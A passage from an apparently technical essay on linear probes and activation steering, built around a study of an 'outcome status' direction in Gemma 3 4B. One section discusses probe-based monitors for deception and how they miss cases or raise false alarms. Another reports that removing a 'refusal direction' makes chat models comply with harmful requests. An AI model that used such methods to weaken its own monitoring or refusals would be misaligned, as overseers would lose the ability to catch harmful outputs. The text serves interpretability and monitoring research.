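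Anyone who reads English can tell from a well-written prompt whether the loss is settled, so the prompt contains that full bit of information. By this argument, the last token's activation also contains it at every layer after the first attention block, and the same would be true in a copy of Gemma with random weights.

A probe can only give a lower bound on this information:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's cross-entropy).

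For example, a probe that is right 90% of the time, and always gives its prediction a probability of 90%, has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits, so the activations must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the label. A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, which is why Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best available probe, however complex. For outcome status, though, we already know the number that the bound would approach.

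Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that, in practice, probes don't measure mutual information very well. In 11 languages, they used probes to estimate how much information about parts of speech is in BERT's activations and in fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. BERT's activations can't contain less of this information, because they determine the word and the word determines its fastText vector. Yet the estimate was higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower than for fastText. Pimentel and colleagues blame the difficulty of learning from limited data. They conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, but admit that ease of extraction is hard to define.

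### Ease of extraction

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a definition. Its motivating example is an encrypted message about an opponent's plans. The message contains a lot of information about the plans in the usual sense, but it is useless to anyone who can't break the code. The theory therefore limits the observer to a family V of prediction methods, such as linear probes, and defines usable information as

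I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

H_V(T | R) is the lowest cross-entropy that any method in V can achieve with the activation, and H_V(T) is the lowest without it. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

A small example shows how a layer could do the same. Suppose your shares have lost value, and an activation has two coordinates, a and b. Coordinate a is 1 if "sold" comes before "kept", b is 1 if "shares" comes before "bonds", and each is −1 otherwise.

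| Text | a | b | a × b | Loss on the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You sold the shares and kept the bonds. | 1 | 1 | 1 | settled |
| You kept the bonds and sold the shares. | −1 | −1 | 1 | settled |
| You kept the shares and sold the bonds. | −1 | 1 | −1 | open |
| You sold the bonds and kept the shares. | 1 | −1 | −1 | open |

Together, a and b determine the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But both classes have the same average activation, (0, 0), and a linear probe minimizes cross-entropy by giving every text a probability of 50%, so the linearly usable information is zero. If an MLP block adds a × b as a third coordinate, a linear probe can classify all four texts correctly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

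Linear decodability therefore shows that information is in a format a linear probe can use. To show that the model produced that format, a researcher also has to show that the information was harder to extract before the model processed the text. *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes training one probe on baseline features together with the activations and another on the baseline features alone, then subtracting the second score from the first. With word counts as the baseline, the difference would measure how much linearly usable information about outcome status Gemma's activations add to the word counts.

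### What later layers could read

The blocks of a transformer take their input from the residual stream through linear maps, so a later block could read whatever a linear probe can. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) proves that if a model reads a feature through such a map, the information about that feature must lie in the same subspace in every context. The proof uses the fact that when the map computes w · x, two activations that give the same result can differ only at right angles to w. The theorem assumes that the model reads the feature linearly, so it can't be used to determine which features a model reads this way.

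Their experiment shows that a model can also use information that is hard to read linearly. They trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, with a neural network in place of the usual linear output layer. In some runs, the model reached about 95% accuracy while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%, compared with about 1% for guessing. In other runs, the model arranged numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded too. Ordinary transformers have a linear output layer, but their MLP blocks are small neural networks that could also use such information. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a property or doesn't use it.

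### Linear readout from random networks

Linear probes can also succeed on untrained networks. Each unit in a random network computes an arbitrary nonlinear function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth function. Kutluozen and colleagues state this as a proposition. For any property that varies smoothly enough with the input, any error ε above zero and any probability below 1, a wide enough random network has, with at least that probability, a linear readout whose average squared error is at most ε.

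A held-out test can rule out overfitting but not this explanation, because the average is over all inputs, including new ones. But the proposition doesn't establish how wide the network must be for a given property, or how many labelled examples are needed to find the readout.

*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports that probes on a version of the language model Pythia-160M with random weights predicted remainders of numbers, such as the remainder after division by 16, well above chance. In a small model for arithmetic, a random encoder did as well as the trained one on properties that depend on the last digits. The two differed only on properties that combine several digit positions. Outcome status is like the last-digit properties when the word "sold" is enough to determine it, but when the reader has to work out what was sold, it is like the properties that combine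 several positions.

#### Reverse predictivity

Kutluozen and colleagues also predict the activations from the property, to distinguish networks organised around a property from those that merely allow a linear readout of it. Forward R² is the share of the property's variance that a linear function of the activations can predict, and reverse R² is the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the property can predict. If an activation has ten uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and one of them is the property itself, the forward R² is 1 but the reverse R² is 0.1.

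Their simulation shows how far the two can diverge. The networks had 1,024 units and took as input 256 random waves computed from two hidden numbers. Some networks learned to predict these numbers through a linear output layer, with or without weight decay, which penalises large weights.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 |
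| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 |

A forward probe can't distinguish the two trained networks, although over a fifth of the variance in one of them is not a linear function of the two hidden numbers. Weight decay probably causes the difference, because it penalizes the large weights needed to read a number from a direction with little variance. It therefore favors networks in which the two numbers account for most of the variance.

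The tests on real models used image-recognition networks. For the positions of people and animals in computer-generated scenes, the pretrained network DINOv3 had an average forward R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same network with random weights. Better regularisation raised the random network's forward R² to 0.66. The reverse R² was 0.18 for the pretrained network and 0.02 for the random one.

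The proposition isn't specific to images, so the objection applies in principle to any probe on a language model. The measurements don't carry over to language models, which Kutluozen and colleagues leave to future work. Their forward results are somewhat reassuring, since random networks with 768 values per activation were not wide enough to match trained ones. Gemma's activations have 2,560 values, and only an untrained-model baseline could show whether that is wide enough for a random network to match the trained one on outcome status.

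#### A rough bound for outcome status

Walsh and Barkett don't report a reverse R², but their results limit how large it could be. With two equally common classes, the label accounts for a variance of |δ|²/4, where δ is the difference between the class averages. A gap of 413 gives about 42,600. Differences within pairs had a standard deviation of about 310, so the variance within a class along the same direction is at least 310²/2, or about 48,000, unless matched prompts have negatively correlated projections. The reverse R² is then at most

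42,600 / (42,600 + 48,000) = 0.47.

The true value is probably much lower, because the other 2,559 dimensions also contribute variance. A low value would only show that outcome status is a small part of what the activations contain. Few single properties could account for much of the variance, because a general-purpose model has to represent many things at once.

Probe accuracy also can't be used to rank properties by how much they contribute to the activations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that probes on the speech model wav2vec2 identified speakers with 94.5% balanced accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%. This gap doesn't show that speaker identity contributes more than speech sounds do. To compare contributions, the study reconstructs the activations from several features together, which lets it control for correlations between the features.

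### Three criteria for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns each into a test with probes:

| Criterion | Test | Outcome status in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The activations carry information about the property. | A probe predicts the property well. | largely met |
| The model uses this information for its task. | Removing the information makes the output worse. | not shown |
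| The activations can be wrong about the property. | Correcting them makes the output better. | no clear evidence |

The last criterion separates representing something from being correlated with it. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be wrong about it, whereas a smoke alarm is wrong when burnt toast sets it off. In Harding's example, BERT incorrectly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If editing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun made BERT accept the sentence, that would support this explanation.

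Harding requires such an edit to affect every plausible probe for the property while leaving probes for all other properties unchanged. No experiment can fully meet this requirement, so Harding treats representation as a matter of degree.

The direction ordered 91% of validation pairs as expected, which is good evidence that the activations carry information about the labels. It is less clear whether the labels capture whether an outcome is settled or a broader contrast between open and closed wording.

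Steering did not reliably change Gemma's bets. Walsh and Barkett also compared the two prompts in each pair and found that the difference between the prompts' projections was almost uncorrelated with the difference in Gemma's wagers (0.07) and chosen risk levels (0.00). Neither method is quite Harding's test for use, which removes information instead of adding it. The test also requires an output that can get worse, but a bet of 50 francs is no more correct than a bet of 100. Asking Gemma to label prompts as "REALIZED" or "PAPER" suits the test better, because the answers can be right or wrong.

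The direction put 67 validation pairs in the wrong order. Gemma's activations may misrepresent the outcome for these prompts, or the probe may decode the activations incorrectly.

The labelling task allows a rough version of the correction test. Walsh and Barkett report overall accuracy and the share of "REALIZED" answers at each steering strength, and the accuracy for each kind of prompt can be calculated from these. Gemma labelled about 21% of the settled prompts correctly when steered towards "settled" at strength 100, and about 89% of the open prompts correctly when steered towards "open" at the same strength. Steering each prompt towards its true status would therefore give an accuracy of about 55%, compared with 52% without steering.

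If pushing activations along a direction improves the model's answers, that is weak evidence that the model had misrepresented outcome status. The researcher uses the correct answer to choose each push, so a direction that only made the word "REALIZED" more likely would produce the same improvement. Showing that the edit corrects outcome status would require checking that it leaves other properties unchanged, including the model's general preference for one word over another.

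### Model, location, feature and dataset

In their survey of the linear representation hypothesis, Lee and colleagues object that most versions of it can't be tested. The circular arrangement of the days of the week already refutes the strong version, that all features are directions. No counterexample can refute the weak version, that some features are directions, because its defenders can always reply that the hypothesis was about other features.

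Lee and colleagues therefore restrict each claim to one model, one location in it, one feature and one distribution of inputs, D. The feature needs a definition that gives the correct value y(x) for every input x, a measure of error and a tolerance ε. It is linearly represented at that location if there are weights W and a constant b for which the expected error is small enough:

E[error(W · activation(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

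The claim that a model represents a feature is separate from the claim that it uses the representation. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention on the activations that changes the output in the corresponding way. One claim can hold without the other, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports for Qwen3 14B.

Changing any part of the definition can change whether a relation counts as linear. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, completed 75% of analogies correctly on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one. In the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, the relation between countries and their capitals was linear, while the relation between companies and their chief executives was not. The survey suggests that such differences may depend on how often the two names appear together in the training data.

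"Linearly represented" in the survey's sense is a much weaker claim than "represents" in Harding's. The survey's definition requires only a successful readout, so a random network could meet it. For outcome status, the claim would concern layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, Walsh and Barkett's two labels, and prompts like those in their validation set. If D consisted of prompts that ask for a bet, the claim would be different and have weaker support. Neither claim has been fully tested, because the definition requires predictions for single prompts and Walsh and Barkett report only comparisons within pairs.

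*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, grades such claims by strength. A feature is weakly decodable if a probe works on inputs like its training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after the researcher alters the inputs, for example by replacing an instruction about one object with an instruction about another. It is steerable if changing the signal changes the model's decisions. On this scale, the evidence shows that outcome status is weakly decodable. Running the probe on the café prompts would test whether it is strongly decodable.

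### Syntax probes and grammatical performance

If probes revealed the knowledge a model relies on, models with better probe scores should do better on tasks that require that knowledge. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this for grammar in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their probes reconstructed which words in a sentence depend on which. They compared the probes' accuracy with the models' scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

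Accuracy on the most common type of syntax probe explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores after adjusting for chance, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "himself" with the nouns they refer to showed a significant relationship with accuracy on any of the three types of probe. Even this result is doubtful, because a control probe for word meaning correlated strongly with another of the grammar tests.

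The result was similar for individual sentences. On some of the hardest tests, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the link that matters most, such as the one between a subject and its verb. The probe's success matched the model's in only 40–60% of cases.

The comparison between models doesn't rule out a moderate relationship. The figures for the common probe imply a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. The sentence-level results are stronger evidence that a successful syntax probe doesn't explain why a model gets a particular sentence right.

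### Probes as monitors

A probe can be useful even if the model doesn't represent the property in Harding's sense. Researchers have adapted probes to monitor models for deception and high-stakes conversations, as Kramár and colleagues recount. A monitor only has to predict the property on the kinds of input it will be used on, and held-out accuracy measures this.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect statements that a source text doesn't support. One model, the observer, reads a source followed by a summary or continuation that another model, the writer, produced. The probe uses only the observer's activation at the final full stop, so it can work whether or not the writer represented its own error.

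With Gemma-2-9B as the observer, the probe had an F1 score of 0.99 on summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail and 0.97 on summaries from the BBC. A probe trained on one dataset also did well on the other. By contrast, the score of a detector based on shared words fell from 0.78 to 0.42 when O'Neill and colleagues applied it to a new dataset.

The probe scored only 0.75 on short stories with a logically contradictory ending, such as a bald man going for a haircut. If half of the endings were contradictory, flagging every story would have scored 0.67, which is only moderately lower. The high scores on news may not apply to natural errors, because GPT-4.1 wrote the unsupported summaries after being instructed to invent a detail, and the probe may have learned to recognise the results of that instruction.

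#### Rare events

Even a monitor that keeps its accuracy in use can produce mostly false alarms if the property is rare. Suppose a probe detects 90% of unsupported summaries and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and that 1% of all summaries are unsupported. Out of 10,000 summaries, 100 are unsupported and the probe catches 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the remaining 9,900, which is 495. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

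90 / (90 + 495) = 15%.

The same probe has very different precision at other base rates:

| Unsupported summaries | Correct alarms per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

Studies usually test probes on balanced datasets, which correspond to the first row. At a base rate of 1%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct. A precision of 15% can still be good enough for a first filter, because a slower, more accurate check would then have to cover only 585 of the 10,000 summaries, which would include 90% of the unsupported ones.

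A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many positive cases when few false alarms are allowed, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured monitors at fixed false-alarm limits. On two benchmarks, monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 detected only 64% and 72% of positive cases when the threshold allowed 5% false alarms.

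Monitors for AI agents face two further difficulties. An agent may take many steps in one task, and each step is another chance for a false alarm. If each of 20 independent steps has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of harmless tasks would trigger at least one. Thresholds can also stop working on new data. On a benchmark of agent tasks, thresholds that Gao had set for 10% false alarms produced 19–20%. Another monitor on that benchmark had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms. A good AUROC therefore didn't guarantee a useful alarm, although the exact detection rate is uncertain with so few positive cases.

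## Testing whether the model uses a direction

Researchers test whether a model uses a probe's direction by changing activations along that direction while the model runs and measuring how the output changes.

### Adding, removing and swapping

For an activation x and a direction v of length one, there are three common interventions:

Adding (steering): x′ = x + αv

Removing (ablation): x′ = x − (x · v)v

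Swapping: x′ = x + (m − x · v)v

Here α is the strength of the push, and m is the average projection of the other class. None of the three changes the part of the activation perpendicular to v.

The table shows them applied to (4, 1, 1), the invented activation for "You sold the shares and took a loss of 200 francs", using the direction v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the earlier example. The open prompts in that example had an average projection of 1.0 onto v.

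| Intervention | Calculation | New activation | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | (4, 1, 1) | 3.2 |
| Add, with α = −2 | (4, 1, 1) − 2v | (2.8, 1, −0.6) | 1.2 |
| Remove | (4, 1, 1) − 3.2v | (2.08, 1, −1.56) | 0 |
| Swap | (4, 1, 1) − 2.2v | (2.68, 1, −0.76) | 1.0 |

Removal sounds neutral, but here it isn't. The two open prompts had projections of 1.6 and 0.4, so a projection of 0 makes the settled prompt look more open than either of them. To avoid this, researchers can set the projection to its average over all prompts:

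x′ = x − ((x − μ) · v)v,

where μ is the average activation. In the example this gives (3.43, 1, 0.24), with a projection of 2.25.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these interventions on one scale. They used the activations of single neurons, but the formula also works for projections. If the two prompts in a matched pair have projections a and a′, changing the first prompt's projection to p is a dose of

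λ = (2p − a − a′) / (a − a′).

A dose of 1 leaves the projection unchanged, a dose of 0 moves it halfway between the two prompts' values, and a dose of −1 moves it to the partner's value. The two prompts about shares have projections of 3.2 and 1.6. For the first, ordinary removal is equivalent to a dose of −3, which moves the projection well past the partner's value, and removal to the average is equivalent to a dose of about −0.2.

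### What each result supports

If adding v changes the output as expected, a push along v is enough to change the behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model normally relies on v. If removing the component along v changes the output, the output depends on that component, at least in the prompts tested. A successful swap is more specific evidence, because the projection stays within its usual range and the output has to change in a predicted way.

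Swapping is a narrow form of activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two uses. Copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into a run without it tests whether those activations are sufficient for the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the replaced activations are necessary for it.

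A null result applies only to the direction, layer, token and strength the researcher tried. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered five Qwen3 models towards concepts such as Paris. At one fixed layer and strength, the share of concepts that passed their tests ranged from 25% to 88% across the models. When they used more concepts, chose the layer and strength on some of them and tested on the rest, the share rose to between 71% and 100%.

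Researchers disagree about whether a probe's performance is a good guide to the best layer for steering. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) found that steering at the layer where the classes were furthest apart, relative to their spread, achieved a median of 83% of the improvement at the best layer. But *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that the most accurate layer for probing emotion ranged from 29% to 100% of the way through a model, while the best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74%. The papers measured probe performance differently, which may explain part of the disagreement, since accuracy can level off while the separation between classes keeps growing. Researchers should test several layers if they have the resources.

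The best probe is also often not the best direction to add. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions between discriminant analysis and the difference of means, with the strength of each adjusted so that all had the same effect on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. This result fits the earlier distinction between reading and displacement directions.

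### How redundancy hides dependence

Suppose a model represents outcome status along two perpendicular directions. The projection onto each direction is 1 for settled losses and −1 for open ones, and the model outputs "settled" when the sum of the two projections is above zero.

| Intervention on one direction | Sum for a settled loss | Sum for an open loss | Do the answers change? |
|---|---|---|---|
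| None | 2 | −2 | |
| Remove | 1 | −1 | no |
| Add −3 | −1 | −5 | yes, for settled losses |

The model uses both directions equally, and removing both would make the sum zero for every prompt. A researcher who knew of only one direction would find that adding it has an effect but removing it does not, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't normally use it.

Later layers can also seem to compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer's output made another attention layer contribute more. Together with changes in the MLP blocks, this restored about 70% of the lost effect in the middle layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) concludes that the effect of an ablation is therefore an unreliable measure of a component's importance. It may still distinguish important components from unimportant ones, because a few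 matter far more than the rest.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation of self-repair, in which removing a neuron also removes later opposition to it. In four models that judged whether statements were true, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. Of 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 52 pushed the verdict the other way, roughly in proportion to the neurons' signal. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score for "true" and a later one subtracts 3 in response. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. The model appears to have repaired 30% of the damage, although it did nothing new after the removal.

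The effect of steering can disappear in a similar way. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering towards happiness at a single layer changed a probe's output at that layer, but the change faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. When steering was applied over a range of layers, the change lasted through to the model's output. Probing later layers after an intervention can therefore help explain a null result.

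### Pushes that disrupt the model

A large push along v can change the output by damaging the computation. Transformers usually rescale activations before each block processes them. Suppose the part of an activation perpendicular to v has length 10, and a push makes the component along v 100. If the next block rescales the whole activation to length 10, the perpendicular part shrinks to about 1, and the block has much less information about the rest of the prompt.

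Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering on a concept rose with steering strength, peaked, and then fell as the model's output deteriorated. They recommend stating strength as a fraction of the activation's length, since the same α can be a small push in one model and a huge one in another.

Several controls help to separate a specific effect from disruption, or a real null from a failed experiment:

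| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Random directions, with pushes of equal length | Any push of this size changes the output. |
| Reversed sign | The push disrupts the model in the same way in both directions. |
| Several strengths | The chosen push was too weak, or strong enough to cause damage. |
| Valid-output check | The changed answers are malformed or meaningless. |
| Positive control task | The method wouldn't work for any property at this layer and token. |

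Reversing the sign of the steering direction should reverse the effect, unless the model already gives one answer nearly every time. As a positive control, a researcher could use the same code, layer and token to steer a property that other studies have steered successfully, such as the language of the answer. If that works but steering the property of interest doesn't, the failure is less likely to be due to a fault in the method.

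Random directions are again an easy control to beat. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, added two harder ones. One was a direction computed in the usual way but from shuffled labels. The other was chosen to change the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the real direction did. Across four models and seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, the real directions did substantially better than all three kinds of control.

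Raj also measured side effects on three general benchmarks and chose the strongest steering that lowered scores by no more than a set number of percentage points on the data used for selection. With a limit of 1 point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both steered the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions, compared with 72.7% with a limit of 3 points.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) were among the first to test systematically whether language models use what probes find. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's activations, then removed the directions it used. They repeated this with a new classifier on what was left until no classifier beat always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. The input included the words BERT was predicting,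 so its accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

Removing information about basic parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced BERT's accuracy to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. Probes could also predict where phrases begin, with 85% accuracy compared with 59% for guessing the most common label, but removing this information left BERT's accuracy at 94.2%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property reduced BERT's accuracy. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase result alone shows that BERT can make its predictions without some information that a probe finds easily.

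Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained the layers after the removal. If accuracy recovers, losing the property can account for the damage. Accuracy recovered for most properties but reached only 73.8% for syntactic role, such as subject or object. The method had taken 738 directions out of activations with only 768 values to remove that property.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and compared the original method with methods that change the activations less. One of these, mean projection, removes one direction per class, computed from class averages. The table shows BERT's accuracy after applying each method and after removing the same number of random directions.

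| Property removed | Original method | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Basic part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property's directions in two of the three cases, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses the properties. With mean projection, removing the property's directions did more damage in all three. BERT seems to depend on all three properties, but much less than the original figures suggested. LEACE, which provably removes all linearly available information about a property, gave similar results.

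*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes two standards for judging interventions. Completeness measures how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity measures how well it preserves other properties. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), is zero. The mean is also zero for an intervention that destroys every property, because it has no selectivity.

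### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests in each of 13 chat models. They reported that adding this direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it at every layer and token made them comply with harmful ones. Removing it at every layer stops later blocks from writing it back.

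Researchers tested many candidate directions and kept the one that changed refusal most effectively with little effect on anything else. Probes are usually selected for accuracy instead, so this direction's success in changing refusal doesn't suggest that a typical probe direction would control behaviour.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later searched for further directions where removing one barely affected the projections onto the others. It found several that overcame refusal significantly more often than random vectors did.

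*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing hate speech or declining an incomplete request. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any one direction made Gemma-2-9B refuse at least 92% of all test prompts, harmful or benign, compared with 50% without steering. Which direction was added mainly affected how the model refused, such as with a moral objection or a confused reply.

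Removing directions gave very different results from adding them. In the same model, removing any one of the 11 directions overturned at most 14% of refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds overturned 81%. The separate directions probably share a component that the mixture captures better. A researcher who had only added the directions might have concluded that each of the 11 was "the" refusal direction.

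### Directions for the output language

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used directions that separate pairs of languages to change the language in which seven models answered. In Qwen 3.5-2B, pushing the activations towards Chinese at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in the answers from almost zero to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a push of the same length in a random direction. Reversing the sign to push Chinese answers towards English reduced the share to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% for the random push.

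Removal had much less effect at most layers. Without intervention, 89% of the characters in the Chinese answers were Chinese. Removing the component along the direction in early or middle layers left this share almost unchanged, and only removal at the final layer reduced it sharply, to 17.6%. Srivastav concludes that the direction is part of a broader representation of language and isn't strictly necessary. Later layers may also be able to restore the component from other information about the language, such as the Chinese words already in the text.

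A further test shows why the valid-output check matters. Srivastav asked Qwen 200 multiple-choice science questions in English while steering it towards Chinese:

| Condition | Responses with Chinese reasoning | Valid answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Moderate steering | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering was the most successful condition when judged only by the language of the responses, but it left the model unable to answer. With moderate steering, 92.5% of valid answers were correct, so most of the lost accuracy came from malformed answers.

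### A carry direction that did not control addition

In 47 + 35, the units add to 12, so a 1 carries to the tens and the answer is 82. Without the carry it would be 72. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes to detect such carries in two versions of Olmo-3-7B, one from early in its training as an assistant and one from the end. At the last token of the prompt, the probes were 71% and 74% accurate, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case.

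Dalton then changed the projection to the average for the opposite carry and measured whether this made the model favour the answer that carry would give, such as 72 over 82. As controls, Dalton made changes of the same length along three random directions at right angles to the probe's direction. Over 73 problems, the carry direction did no better than the controls. The difference in log probability was 0.004 for the early version and −0.002 for the final one. A difference of 0.012, the top of the wider 95% interval, would raise the odds of the altered answer by only about 1%.

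This null result is precise, but it covers only a narrow intervention. Dalton changed one token at one layer at a time, testing layers 16 and 24 and three token positions. At one of those positions, two-thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, the early version's probes were no better than guessing and the final version's were only slightly better, so there was little carry information to swap. Dalton also took the direction from logistic regression, and Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that a difference of means might have worked better.

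Dalton also tried broader interventions. Swapping a learned part of the activation, covering about half of its dimensions, produced the exact predicted answer in 1.6% of test cases for the early version and 12.5% for the final one. Copying the activations of eight consecutive tokens from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the exact predicted answer. These failures make it less likely that the choice of a single direction was the only problem, but the model could still represent carries across more tokens or layers.

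In another experiment, Dalton chose ten problems that both versions of the model could solve without help, and gave them complete written reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. The early version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the final version on seven. This showed that a manipulation could change the models' answers, but it is only a partial positive control because it changed the text and not the activations. Successfully swapping some other property at the same layers and tokens would have been a closer test.

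### Splitting a truth probe into features

A direction can also combine parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated them with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ measures how active that direction is in x. Training keeps most of the fᵢ at zero for any one activation. Researchers call each direction, together with its activity, a feature. Tiwari and colleagues used an existing autoencoder with 16,384 features for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

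The probe was Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction, w. Each prompt gave Gemma a factual statement and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by |w · dᵢ|, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by how much a small change in fᵢ would affect the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, although chance would give fewer than one.

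They then removed sets of features S from the activation,

x′ = x − ∑ fᵢdᵢ, for i in S,

and counted how many answers flipped. Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing 16 features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Every answer was still "True" or "False". Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18%, so the model depends on this direction to some extent. The 54 shared features could exceed 18% because removing them also removes components at right angles to the probe direction.

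The shared features had an advantage, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their estimated effect on the answer. But this estimate was a poor guide on its own, as a comparison of sets of 16 features shows:

| How the features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe, combined with activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
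| Alignment only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Estimated effect on the answer only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The first row complicates the claim that the probe and the model rely on different features. Tiwari and colleagues chose this set for its contribution to the probe's output, without using the model's answers, yet it flipped the most answers. Alignment alone is misleading because it ignores how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's output, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 adds 1.5. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features also narrowed, to 12.2% versus 8.5%.

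In one test, removing shared features flipped 90 of Gemma's answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The removal made Gemma say "False" more often instead of making it more honest, and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The features might carry evidence that a statement is true, or they might just make the word "True" more likely. Asking for "A" or "B" instead, and switching which letter means "true" between prompts, would help separate these explanations.

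## Why the outcome-status direction did not change risk choices

Walsh and Barkett pushed Gemma's activations towards "settled" and towards "open", and its bets hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that Gemma's bets barely depend on outcome status, so even a perfect direction for outcome status would hardly change them. Checking this requires the average difference between Gemma's bets on the two prompts in a pair, which the paper doesn't report.

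### Bets without steering

The behavioural part of the study used 25 models. Each prompt described an earlier gain or loss and asked for two whole numbers, a wager of 1 to 1,000 francs for the next session and a risk level of 1 to 5 for a slot machine. The prompts covered 11 conditions, such as a large paper loss or a small realised one. Of the 54,450 answers, 98% had a valid wager and 91% had a valid risk level.

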